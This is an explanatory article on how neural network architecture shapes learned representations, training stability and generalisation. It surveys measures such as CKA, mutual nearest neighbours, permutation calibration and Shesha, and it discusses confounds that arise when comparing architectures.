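# How neural network architecture shapes what a model learns: coherent representations, stable training and generalisation

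## What architecture, representation, coherence and stability mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, from a handful in a classroom example to hundreds of billions in a large language model. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. One common activation function, the ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The first layer receives the input, such as pixels or words in numerical form, and the last layer gives the answer.

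Training sets the network's weights. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones on the training examples. Gradient descent computes which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the direction from a small random batch of examples at each step. Researchers hold some examples back as a test set, and performance on those shows how well the network generalises.

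A network's architecture is the part that training does not change: which units connect, which connections share a weight, the number of layers (depth), the number of units in each layer (width), the activation function, and any normalisation (steps that rescale activations). A representation consists of the activations that a layer produces for a set of inputs. For example, recording the activations of a 50-unit layer for 1,000 inputs gives a matrix of 1,000 rows and 50 columns, where each row is the whole layer's response to one input and each column is one unit's activations across all the inputs.

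Some architectures may generalise better because their representations are more coherent and stable, and people often defend an architecture on these grounds. But "coherent", "stable" and "generalise" each have several meanings, and evidence for one meaning is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

### Four architectures

In a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and each connection has its own weight. The wiring does not distinguish neighbouring pixels in an input image from distant ones.

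A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the input, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, describe this as an assumption, built in before training, that the same local pattern is meaningful everywhere.

Recurrent networks process a sequence one element at a time. At every step, they use the same weights to combine the new element with a running state, which carries information from earlier elements.

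The transformer is the usual architecture for language models. In an operation called attention, each position in a sequence takes a weighted average of information from other positions, near or far, using weights computed from the content. A small fully connected network then processes each position separately. Both operations add their results to a running sum, called the residual stream, which later layers read.

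### What a network can express and what it learns

An architecture determines which functions a network can compute with some choice of weights. This is its expressive power, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats separately from whether training finds a good function and whether that function works on new data. A network with too little expressive power for a task cannot learn it. For example, *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) describes a two-layer network that cannot represent certain tasks in modular (clock-face) arithmetic, and gradient descent never fits even the training examples for those tasks. Training can also fail when the network has enough expressive power. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that networks with certain abilities exist, but notes that gradient descent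 may not find them.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied functions of seven yes-or-no variables, which have 128 possible inputs, and trained a network on 64 of them. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit those 64 perfectly but differ on the rest. A learner that picks among these functions at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Trained networks do far better when the target function is simple, so something must make them favour some of the fitting functions over others.

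In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias, here called inductive bias, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). Simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure. Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity by how far a compression algorithm could shrink a function's table of outputs. When they drew weights at random, simple functions turned up far more often than complex ones. Widening the spread of the initial weights without changing the architecture weakened this tendency, and error on simple targets rose markedly. Inductive bias therefore depends on the whole training set-up, not on architecture alone.

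The architecture determines which functions a network can represent and makes some of them more likely than others. The optimiser (SGD or a relative) shifts those odds further, usually by more when data are scarce. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) adopts a simpler division, in which the architecture fixes the set of available functions and the optimiser picks one. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested the architecture's effect without the optimiser. For small networks with two-valued weights, they estimated the typical test accuracy among all weight settings that classify every training image correctly. With 600 handwritten digits for training, the typical setting of their base network reached 75.0%, where guessing would give 10%, and gradient descent reached 88.5%. With 30 digits, the figures were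 28.5% and 58.7%.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) argues for making architectures as expressive as possible without worrying about inductive bias, as long as they remain trainable and scalable. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence against this view in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*. They replaced a transformer's activation functions and attention formula with curves tuned for one task, froze the curves, and retrained from scratch. Training converged two to three times faster on two arithmetic tasks, and large differences between random seeds disappeared on some tasks. But few of the gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, and the improvements on ordinary language were small. The *Olmo Hybrid* position therefore still seems reasonable for general-purpose language models.

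Simplicity bias can also hurt. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the rule with the smallest total cost in bits:

total cost = L + N × D

Here L is the length of the rule's description in bits, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose the task is to tell water birds from land birds. A rule that checks for water in the background is short and often works, while a rule based on the bird's anatomy is longer and more accurate. If the anatomy rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, it gives a smaller total only with more than 10,000 examples. With fewer, the learner uses the background rule and misclassifies a duck in a field. The model also predicts that, with far more data, the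 learner will fail differently, by adopting an even longer rule that exploits quirks of the training environments.

Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay from the first pass through the data at which training accuracy reaches 99% to the first at which accuracy on held-out examples reaches 98%. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that grokking also occurs outside deep networks, in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They also proved that training settings alone can lengthen or remove the delay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) adds that fitting the data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are distinct events, so similar learning curves can have different causes.

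### Coherence, and two ways to add

A network is coherent to the degree that it represents each concept with one reusable mechanism and keeps that mechanism separate from unrelated ones. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls coherent representations "unified" and "factored", and incoherent ones "fractured" and "entangled".

For example, suppose two networks add numbers *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 50. A third input, *c*, gives the context, with 0 for a physics problem and 1 for a calculus problem. The correct answer is *a* + *b* in both contexts.

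- The shared network has one hidden unit, ReLU(*a* + *b*), and outputs its activation.
- The duplicated network has two hidden units, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 100*c*) and ReLU(*a* + *b* − 100(1 − *c*)), and outputs their sum. In physics the large negative term silences the second unit; in calculus it silences the first.

Both networks give the right answer on every permitted input, so no test of their outputs on those inputs can tell them apart. Suppose we raise the weight on *a* from 1 to 2 in the shared network, and make the same change in only the physics unit of the duplicated network.

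| *a*, *b*, context | Both networks before | Shared network after | Duplicated network after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, physics | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 3, 4, calculus | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 10, 5, physics | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 10, 5, calculus | 15 | 25 | 15 |

Whether this favours the shared network depends on whether the change was harmful or helpful. The duplicated network limits damage to one context. But an improvement benefits every context in the shared network, while the duplicated network has to learn it again. Gradient descent on physics examples will not help the calculus unit learn it, because that unit is inactive on them and its weights receive no update. Kumar and colleagues are describing an improvement when they argue that a better method of arithmetic, learned for calculus, would not carry over to physics.

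The other half of coherence, separateness, also needs a test that intervenes on the network. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tests whether one computation can be disrupted while another is spared, and vice versa. In language models, this was possible for syntax and meaning even though the same units took part in both, so looking at which units are active would not have revealed the separation.

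The terms above describe a single network, whereas representational alignment is agreement between two networks' representations of the same inputs, measured with similarity scores. Two networks could be closely aligned because their representations are incoherent in the same way. Networks can also compute the same function with different representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved this for networks with two layers of weights and no activation function, which compute W₂W₁x for an input x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden representation but leaves the output exactly the same. This allows so much freedom that they could arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational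 Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the result to networks with activation functions and one hidden layer. Adding, duplicating or rescaling units in these networks can make the geometry of two representations almost uncorrelated without changing the function the network computes.

### Stability while training, remembering and learning anew

Training stability means that signals, gradients and loss stay within a workable range during training. *Taming Curvature* (2026) lists loss spikes, gradient blow-ups and divergence as failures of stability. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open language models, flags a spike when the loss at a step exceeds the median over the preceding 1% of the run by more than five times the normal local variation. A good final score does not imply a stable run. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical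 principles* (2026) reports that models with state-of-the-art results are often very fragile to small disturbances during training.

Retention is a separate property: how well a network still performs on earlier material after learning something else. A decline in retention is called forgetting, while a decline in the ability to keep learning is called loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested for loss of plasticity by training language models in repeated cycles through eight languages. After each cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on a fixed amount of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. This test doesn't measure retention, so a network could do well on it even if it had forgotten English.

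Freezing the weights is the easiest way to retain everything a network has learned, but it also ends learning. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) therefore warns against confusing stability with immutability, and recommends assessing retention and plasticity together. Neither requires the representation to stay fixed. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, Q can change gradually without affecting the output. This kind of change, in which the encoding shifts while behaviour stays constant, is called representational drift.

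### Generalisation to new examples, combinations and tasks

The usual test set comes from the same source as the training data, so it measures generalisation to new examples of the same kind. Generalising to new combinations of known parts is harder. Teney and colleagues trained transformers to copy sequences of 2 to 10 symbols and tested them on sequences of 16 to 20. The standard transformer failed completely, even though all the symbols were familiar. The duck in a field is another example, because it pairs a known kind of bird with a known kind of background.

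Generalisation to a new task means that earlier learning makes later learning faster or better. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that the early cycles of other languages made Vietnamese slightly easier for their larger models to learn.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. The two adding networks agree on every input up to 50. Given 80 and 60, the shared network returns 140, but the duplicated one returns 180 because 140 is large enough to activate the unit that should stay inactive. This error comes from how the example switches between contexts, but no test set limited to the original range would have revealed it.

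### The causal chain

The causal claim for an architecture is that it changes the representation or the training dynamics, and that this change improves generalisation. Each part of this claim needs separate evidence.

To show that architecture affects representations or training dynamics, one has to train networks that differ only in architecture, with the same data, optimiser, parameter count and training budget, over several random seeds, and then measure those internal properties directly. This is hard enough that *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* calls such comparisons "delicate" and keeps to one architecture. Kumar and colleagues compared two networks with the same output and very different internal representations, but both had the same architecture. One came from an evolutionary search guided by human choices and the other from SGD, so the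 difference comes from how the weights were found rather than from architecture.

The best evidence that a network's representation or dynamics affect generalisation is an experiment that changes one of them, holds the architecture and the fit to the training data constant, and measures whether generalisation changes. A correlation across many networks is weaker evidence, because data or training settings could affect both the internal property and generalisation. Kumar and colleagues argue that fractured representations harm generalisation, but their experiments do not establish this.

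Evidence that architecture affects generalisation does not show whether coherent representations are the reason. Teney and colleagues show that changing a transformer's activation functions can improve generalisation on algorithmic tasks. The change could work by making representations more coherent, or by making a good solution easier for gradient descent to find. A good test score does not establish that representations are coherent either. Braun and colleagues proved that, in their linear networks, the level of generalisation error does not force the representation to reflect the structure of the task, but robustness to random noise in the weights does.

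## How to measure the similarity and consistency of representations

To test whether architecture changes what a network represents, researchers compare the activations of networks with different architectures. They also compare copies of one architecture trained from different random seeds, or one network at two points in training. Each comparison uses two activation matrices, X and Y, whose rows are the same inputs in the same order and whose columns are units. Unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in the other, and the networks may have different widths. Most measures therefore compare relations between inputs, such as which images lie close together in each representation, and the resulting scores measure representational alignment rather than coherence.

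### CKA and mutual k-nearest neighbours

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall geometry of two representations. First subtract each column's mean, so that every unit's activations average zero. Then:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator grows when units in one network vary together with units in the other, and the denominator rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. An equivalent method builds a table for each network of the inner products between its representations of all pairs of inputs, then measures how closely the two tables match.

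Linear CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated, reflected, shifted or multiplied by a constant, but it usually changes when some directions are stretched more than others. The matrix Q of Braun and colleagues, which changes a linear network's hidden layer but not its output, can therefore lower the CKA between two networks that compute the same function.

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) compares local structure. For each input i, list its k nearest other inputs in each representation, and call the lists N_X(i) and N_Y(i). Then:

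mKNN(X, Y) = the average over all inputs i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Any change that preserves every neighbour list leaves this score unchanged, even if it greatly alters the distances.

The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose two networks each have a layer with a single unit, and we record each unit's activation for six photographs.

| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Dog 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
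| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 103 | 101 |

Linear CKA is 0.999 because the gap between cats and dogs accounts for nearly all the variation. With k = 1, the neighbour score is 0 because cat 1's nearest neighbour is cat 2 in network A and cat 3 in network B, and the other five photographs also change neighbours. With k = 2, the score is 1 because every cat's two nearest neighbours are the other two cats in both networks. A neighbour score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which k was used.

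### Chance similarity in wide networks

Two unrelated representations should score about zero, but CKA often gives them a much higher score. In a wide layer of random activations, each input is about equally far from all the others and similar only to itself, so the table of inner products has large entries on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Two such tables match well even though the networks have nothing in common.

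Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact chance level, which is the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs of one network:

chance CKA = √(P_X × P_Y) / (n − 1)

P is the participation ratio, which measures how many directions a representation's variation effectively spreads over, and n is the number of inputs. For independent Gaussian activations of width d, P is about nd/(n + d), so the chance level, P/n, is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that gives 0.09 for layers of 100 units and 0.5 for layers of 1,000 units. Lowering it to 0.05 for layers of 1,000 units would take 19,000 inputs. Trained networks usually concentrate their variation in fewer directions than they have units, so their chance level is lower than the Gaussian formula suggests, but it still rises with P.

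The chance level of the neighbour score is k/(n − 1), whatever the width. With k = 10 and 1,000 inputs, it is 0.01.

Width also inflates CKA when two networks share some signal. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) analysed pairs of Gaussian representations that are partly the same signal and partly independent noise. If half the variance is shared, the true CKA is 0.25, but with a fixed number of inputs, the measured value approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

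Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal of each similarity table and corrects for the number of inputs, which brings the chance level to zero. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to a representation or shuffling the pairing raised ordinary CKA, although neither creates a real correspondence. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that recording only some of a layer's units also distorts CKA, a problem that debiasing does not solve.

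### Chance similarity in deep networks

Researchers seldom know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so many compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed around the chance level, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above chance on average, and the highest of 2,304 about 3.5. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces this upward bias but does not remove it.

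Gröger and colleagues confirmed the effect using random matrices in place of layers. The highest CKA between unrelated "networks" was greater when they had 128 layers than when they had 2. Correcting the score for each pair of layers and then taking the highest still favoured the deeper networks. Deep networks also tend to be wide, so the errors from depth and width often add up.

### Permutation calibration

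Gröger and colleagues correct both errors by measuring how high the reported score goes when the two networks have no relationship. The procedure works with any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score exactly as it will be reported. If that is the highest CKA over all pairs of layers, compute that highest value.
2. Shuffle the rows of one network's matrices, so that its response to one input sits beside the other network's response to a different input. Use the same shuffle for all its layers.
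3. Recompute the whole reported score, including the search over layers. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, for example 200 times.
4. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one. For a 5% false-positive rate, the threshold τ is the 191st smallest of the 201.
5. Set the calibrated score to (real score − τ) / (1 − τ), or to zero if the real score is below τ.

Suppose two pairs of networks both have a raw score of 0.60. If the threshold is 0.10 for the narrow pair and 0.52 for the wide pair, their calibrated scores are 0.56 and 0.17. A perfect match still scores 1. The p-value is the share of the 201 scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one.

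The method assumes that, if the networks were unrelated, any input could have been paired with any other. This assumption fails for grouped inputs, such as many frames from each of a few videos, so the shuffles have to preserve the grouping.

### Do networks converge on one representation?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, architecture would have less influence on what networks represent as they become more capable.

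Gröger and colleagues retested this with 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. They took the highest score over layers, as the original study had done, and measured its correlation with the language model's capability. Calibration cut this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA but left it near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. A version of CKA that responds mainly to small distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the networks matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which limits the convergence to local neighbourhoods.

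Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why neighbourhoods might agree between networks when distances do not. They model each representation as a sum of a few directions, one for each attribute of the input. Inputs that share many attributes lie close together in any good network, but networks weight the attributes differently, so the distances differ.

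They also dispute that the effect of width is pure chance. Wider layers have room for attribute directions that interfere less with each other, which could make networks truly more similar. Across 30 models, the attribute directions they extracted were closer to perpendicular in the wider models. This is a fair objection to arguing from random Gaussian matrices, but it has less force against permutation calibration, which shuffles the networks' real activations and so keeps each network's structure.

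In October 2026 Shi and colleagues gave a more general account of why studies of convergence disagree. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. The main criteria then run from strongest to weakest:

- The networks agree on all distances between inputs.
- They agree on all distances up to a common scale. Linear CKA depends on the distances at this level.
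- They agree on the order of all distances, from the closest pair of inputs to the farthest.
- Starting from each input, they rank the others in the same order of distance.
- They agree on each input's k nearest neighbours.

Some criteria can't be ranked against each other because neither implies the other, so the full set forms a branching order called a lattice. The Lattice Representation Hypothesis holds that studies reach conflicting conclusions about the same networks because they apply criteria from different points in the lattice. The Platonic hypothesis makes a claim at the top, where the criteria are strictest, but its main evidence is neighbour overlap, a weaker criterion near the bottom.

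Shi and colleagues tested 136 pairs of vision and language models and found that the networks differ in how they order distances, not just by a smooth stretching that keeps the order. Such a stretching would lower CKA and preserve neighbours, but allowing any order-preserving curve explained at most 0.12% more of the mismatch, at the median, than a straight line did.

Their most important finding for anyone using calibration is that calibration alone can create or hide a trend. If an analyst estimates the chance level by shuffling the inputs and taking the highest CKA over layers, the estimate comes from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that matched best. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.45 and a large model's is 0.50, while the highest chance levels among their layers are 0.15 and 0.40. The calibrated scores are then 0.35 and 0.17, so the order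 reverses even if the large model's best-matching layers had a low chance level.

Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real language models. The figures below are rank correlations between model size and the highest CKA with vision models.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
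| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any model family when depth was fixed at the middle or last layer. Global convergence is therefore an open question, and the drop from 0.86 to 0.45 is weaker evidence against it than it first appears. The evidence for convergence is also thin, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends are each based on only three model sizes.

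Agreement on neighbours persists after calibration in both studies, but it depends on preprocessing. The original study clipped extreme activations before scaling each row to unit length. With clipping, the neighbour score at middle depth rose with model size in the BLOOMZ family, with a correlation of 0.84. When Shi and colleagues scaled the rows without clipping, the correlation was −0.92, and the CKA trend also reversed.

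Neighbour scores also depend on the number of inputs. As Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of photographs from 256 to 16,384 with k fixed at 10, the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. With more photographs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it, so the score measures agreement at a finer scale. The chance level also falls, and relative to chance the score rises from about 2 times to about 14 times. Scores stayed nearly constant when k grew in proportion to the number of inputs. These effects could also explain a similar fall that *Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 study, had taken as a sign that the networks share only coarse structure.

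The lattice account also applies to networks trained separately. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input through a linear hidden layer, and counted a pair as matching if its CKA was at least 0.99. None of 48 pairs trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) matched at any finite training-set size, but pairs trained with it matched reliably with 4,096 or more training examples. A training setting such as weight decay could therefore cause a difference in CKA between two architectures.

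### Consistency within one representation

CKA and neighbour scores compare two representations. Shesha, a measure introduced by Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, concerns only one. It estimates how well half of a layer's units reproduce the geometry found in the other half:

1. Split the units at random into two equal halves.
2. Within each half, compute the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between every pair of inputs.
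3. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists of distances.
4. Repeat for many splits, 30 in Raju's experiments, and average.

A score near 1 means that both halves of the units represent the same inputs as alike, and a score near 0 means that the similarities in one half are unrelated to those in the other.

Two representations with a CKA of exactly 1 can have different Shesha scores. Raju proves this with a layer of four units and four inputs. We can think of the inputs as objects that vary in size and colour. In the first representation, units 1 and 3 encode size and units 2 and 4 encode colour. The second representation is the same except that units 1 and 3 are rotated into each other.

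| Object | Units 1–4 before | Units 1–4 after |
|---|---|---|
| Large red | 2, 1, 2, 1 | −0.4, 1, 2.8, 1 |
| Large blue | 2, −1, 2, −1 | −0.4, −1, 2.8, −1 |
| Small red | −2, 1, −2, 1 | 0.4, 1, −2.8, 1 |
| Small blue | −2, −1, −2, −1 | 0.4, −1, −2.8, −1 |

The rotation preserves every distance between objects when we use all four units, so CKA is 1. Four units can be split into halves in three ways. Before the rotation, two of these splits put one size unit and one colour unit in each half, and the correlation between the halves is 1. The third split separates size from colour and gives a correlation of −0.5, so the average is 0.5. After the rotation, unit 1 carries little information about size and unit 3 carries a lot. The two mixed splits now compare a half dominated by colour with a half dominated by size, and their correlation drops to 0.5. The average falls to 1/6. In a larger example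 with 64 units, a rotation lowered Shesha from 0.903 to about zero, while CKA stayed at 1.

Shesha is useful when an analysis relies on only some of a layer's units, as in pruning or in training a classifier on selected units. Raju tested 170 vision models and found that, on five of six datasets, higher Shesha scores were associated with more consistent results across random halves of the units, after controlling for how well the representation suited the task.

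Shesha is not a general measure of quality. The DINOv2 vision models transfer well to new tasks but fell in the bottom quarter for Shesha on five of the six datasets, and Shesha had no consistent relationship with robustness to corrupted images. Shesha also depends on optimiser settings as well as architecture. When Raju trained one convolutional network with different optimiser settings, average Shesha ranged from 0.806 to 0.872, while test accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.6%. Raju calls the property that Shesha measures geometric stability, but it is unrelated to training stability and to retention.

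### Functional tests

None of these scores shows whether a network uses the structure they detect. Functional tests provide better evidence of this because they connect activations to outputs.

Stitching joins the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B through a small trainable map, usually something simple such as a linear layer. Researchers freeze both networks, train only the map, and measure the accuracy of the combined network. High accuracy means that B's later layers can use A's representation, but stitching in one direction is not enough to show that the two representations are similar. If A's layer encodes shape and colour while B's encodes only colour, a map from A to B can extract the colour, but no map from B to A can recover the missing shape. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore requires a good map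 in each direction before calling two representations functionally similar for a task.

Networks that can be stitched together may still work differently. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses such networks, which learned the same task from different visual cues. For example, if every cow in the training set stands on grass, one network might detect cows and another grass, and a map from one signal to the other would keep accuracy high. Testing the stitched network on cows indoors would reveal the difference.

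Probing trains a simple classifier to predict some property, such as an object's colour, from a layer's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not have learned it during training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports that one simple property could be predicted from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

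Researchers can remove part of a representation (ablation) or alter it to see whether the output changes. In a trained network that output two properties, Lampinen and colleagues found the direction in activation space associated with each. Moving the activations along one direction flipped the network's output for that property and left its output for the other intact, except when the change was extremely large. This is good evidence that the network used the two directions separately. Varying a single weight across a range of values can also reveal how a network organises its computation.

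### Strong features are not always important ones

The same experiments revealed a bias that affects most similarity scores. Lampinen and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 32 binary inputs to report an easy property, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and both mattered equally to its output, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer.

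Training on the hard property first reduced this imbalance. Properties present in 10% of examples accounted for less variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers, properties that came earlier in the output accounted for more variation.

A method that concentrates on the largest variation can therefore miss half of what a network does. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two strongest directions in the layer, the network still classified the easy property perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance. CKA has the same weakness. When Raju removed the strongest direction from a synthetic representation, its CKA with the original fell to 0.27.

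Comparisons between networks can be badly misleading. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which correlates the distances between representations of inputs in one network with those in another, to compare networks trained on different pairs of properties. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even scored as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy properties.

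Architecture also changes the bias. On images of single objects, convolutional networks without residual connections (links that add a layer's input to its output) represented colour most strongly. Networks with residual connections represented shape most strongly, although colour was the easiest property for both to learn. A similarity score would show a large difference between the two architectures even though both identify the same properties. However, on images with three objects and simpler labels, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

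### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on the claim.

| Claim | Measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers have the same overall geometry | Debiased linear CKA | A few strong features dominate the score |
| Two layers agree on which inputs are alike | Mutual k-nearest neighbours | The result depends on k, the number of inputs and preprocessing |
| Half of a layer's units reproduce its geometry | Shesha | Rotating the layer changes the score |
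| One network can use another's representation | Stitching in both directions | The networks may rely on different cues |
| A layer contains certain information | Probing | An untrained network may contain it too |
| A network uses that information | Ablation or another intervention | A very large change may disrupt other functions |

For a comparison of architectures, a reasonable procedure is:

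1. Choose the inputs, the preprocessing and the layers before looking at any scores. Matching layers by relative depth avoids a search.
2. Use many more inputs than units where possible. For neighbour scores, try several values of k, and keep k in proportion to the number of inputs when comparing datasets of different sizes.
3. Calibrate by shuffling. If a search over layers is unavoidable, calibrate the whole search and also report fixed layers, since calibrating a maximum can reverse a trend.
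4. Compare untrained networks of the same architectures, with the same inputs and the same analysis.
5. Compare several trained copies of each architecture that differ only in their random seed. If two copies of one architecture have a CKA of 0.7, a CKA of 0.7 between architectures is no sign that architecture made a difference.
6. Check any important conclusion with an intervention.

Step 4 is necessary because shuffling also removes the similarity that comes from the inputs themselves. Two nearly identical photographs produce similar activations in almost any network, trained or not, so unrelated networks can easily pass a shuffling test. In one study, untrained models resembled each other more than trained ones did. If two architectures have a calibrated score of 0.35 before training and 0.4 after it, most of their similarity did not come from training.

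## How to separate the effect of architecture from optimiser, scale and data

Networks meant to differ only in architecture often also differ in size, training budget, tuning or data. Even two copies of the same network differ by chance.

### Faults in comparisons, and how to avoid them

"Equal size" can mean equal parameters or equal compute, and networks matched on one can differ on the other. A convolutional layer that applies 324 weights at 196 positions performs 63,504 multiplications, while a fully connected layer with 324 weights performs 324. When Pakman and colleagues added such a convolution to their base network, the parameter count rose by 0.4%, but the multiplications per image rose by about half. A careful study compares the architectures once at equal parameters and once at equal training compute. If the same architecture does better both times, a difference in size is unlikely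 to explain the result.

Comparing models after the same number of training steps can also mislead. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* reports that larger image generators reached better quality but began copying their training images sooner. At a given step, a larger model may therefore already be copying while a smaller one is not. It is safer to record the whole run and compare models at points chosen in advance, such as equal compute or equal training loss.

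Unequal tuning can hide a large difference or create one. In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues compared SGD with guess-and-check, which draws random weights until they fit the training data. The two methods seemed to generalise about equally well. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which makes the weights smaller in layers with more inputs, SGD reached 96.3% and guess-and-check's accuracy did not change. The large initial weights had produced large outputs, which made the loss and its gradients nearly vanish as soon as the network classified the training images correctly. SGD then stopped improving.

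If researchers tune a new architecture at length and run the old one with default settings, the comparison mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of architecture. Giving both the same learning rate does not solve the problem, because their best learning rates may differ. Each architecture needs its own search, with the same number of trials and with settings chosen on validation data rather than the test set. If the best learning rate lies at the edge of the search range, the range was too narrow. A new optimiser, such as Muon, requires a new search.

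With too few random seeds, chance differences can be mistaken for effects of architecture. With 300 training digits, Pakman and colleagues' base network reached 78.3 ± 8.0% under SGD and their deeper network 77.0 ± 5.1%. If these spreads are standard deviations across normally distributed runs, a single run of each would put the deeper network ahead about 45% of the time. The 1.3-point gap would be twice its standard error only after more than 200 runs of each. Few studies can train that many large networks, so they should report the spread and treat small gaps as unresolved. Training both networks on the same subsets of data also helps, because differences between subsets then partly cancel.

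Data must match in amount, selection and preprocessing, so comparisons between published model families are weak evidence about architecture. Even a well-matched result may hold for only one amount of data. In Pakman and colleagues' deeper network, the typical weight setting that fitted 300 training images of digits had a test accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 66.6% in their base network. With 600 images, the deeper network had the lower accuracy, 72.9% compared with 75.0%.

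The measure used to compare architectures can itself change with the architecture, as CKA does with width. Multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by ten changes the loss without changing any classification, so Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by a product of its weight sizes before computing the loss. Among random networks with similar normalised loss, wider networks generalised better. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input, wider networks generalised worse. Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no such correction.

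### Lazy training and feature learning

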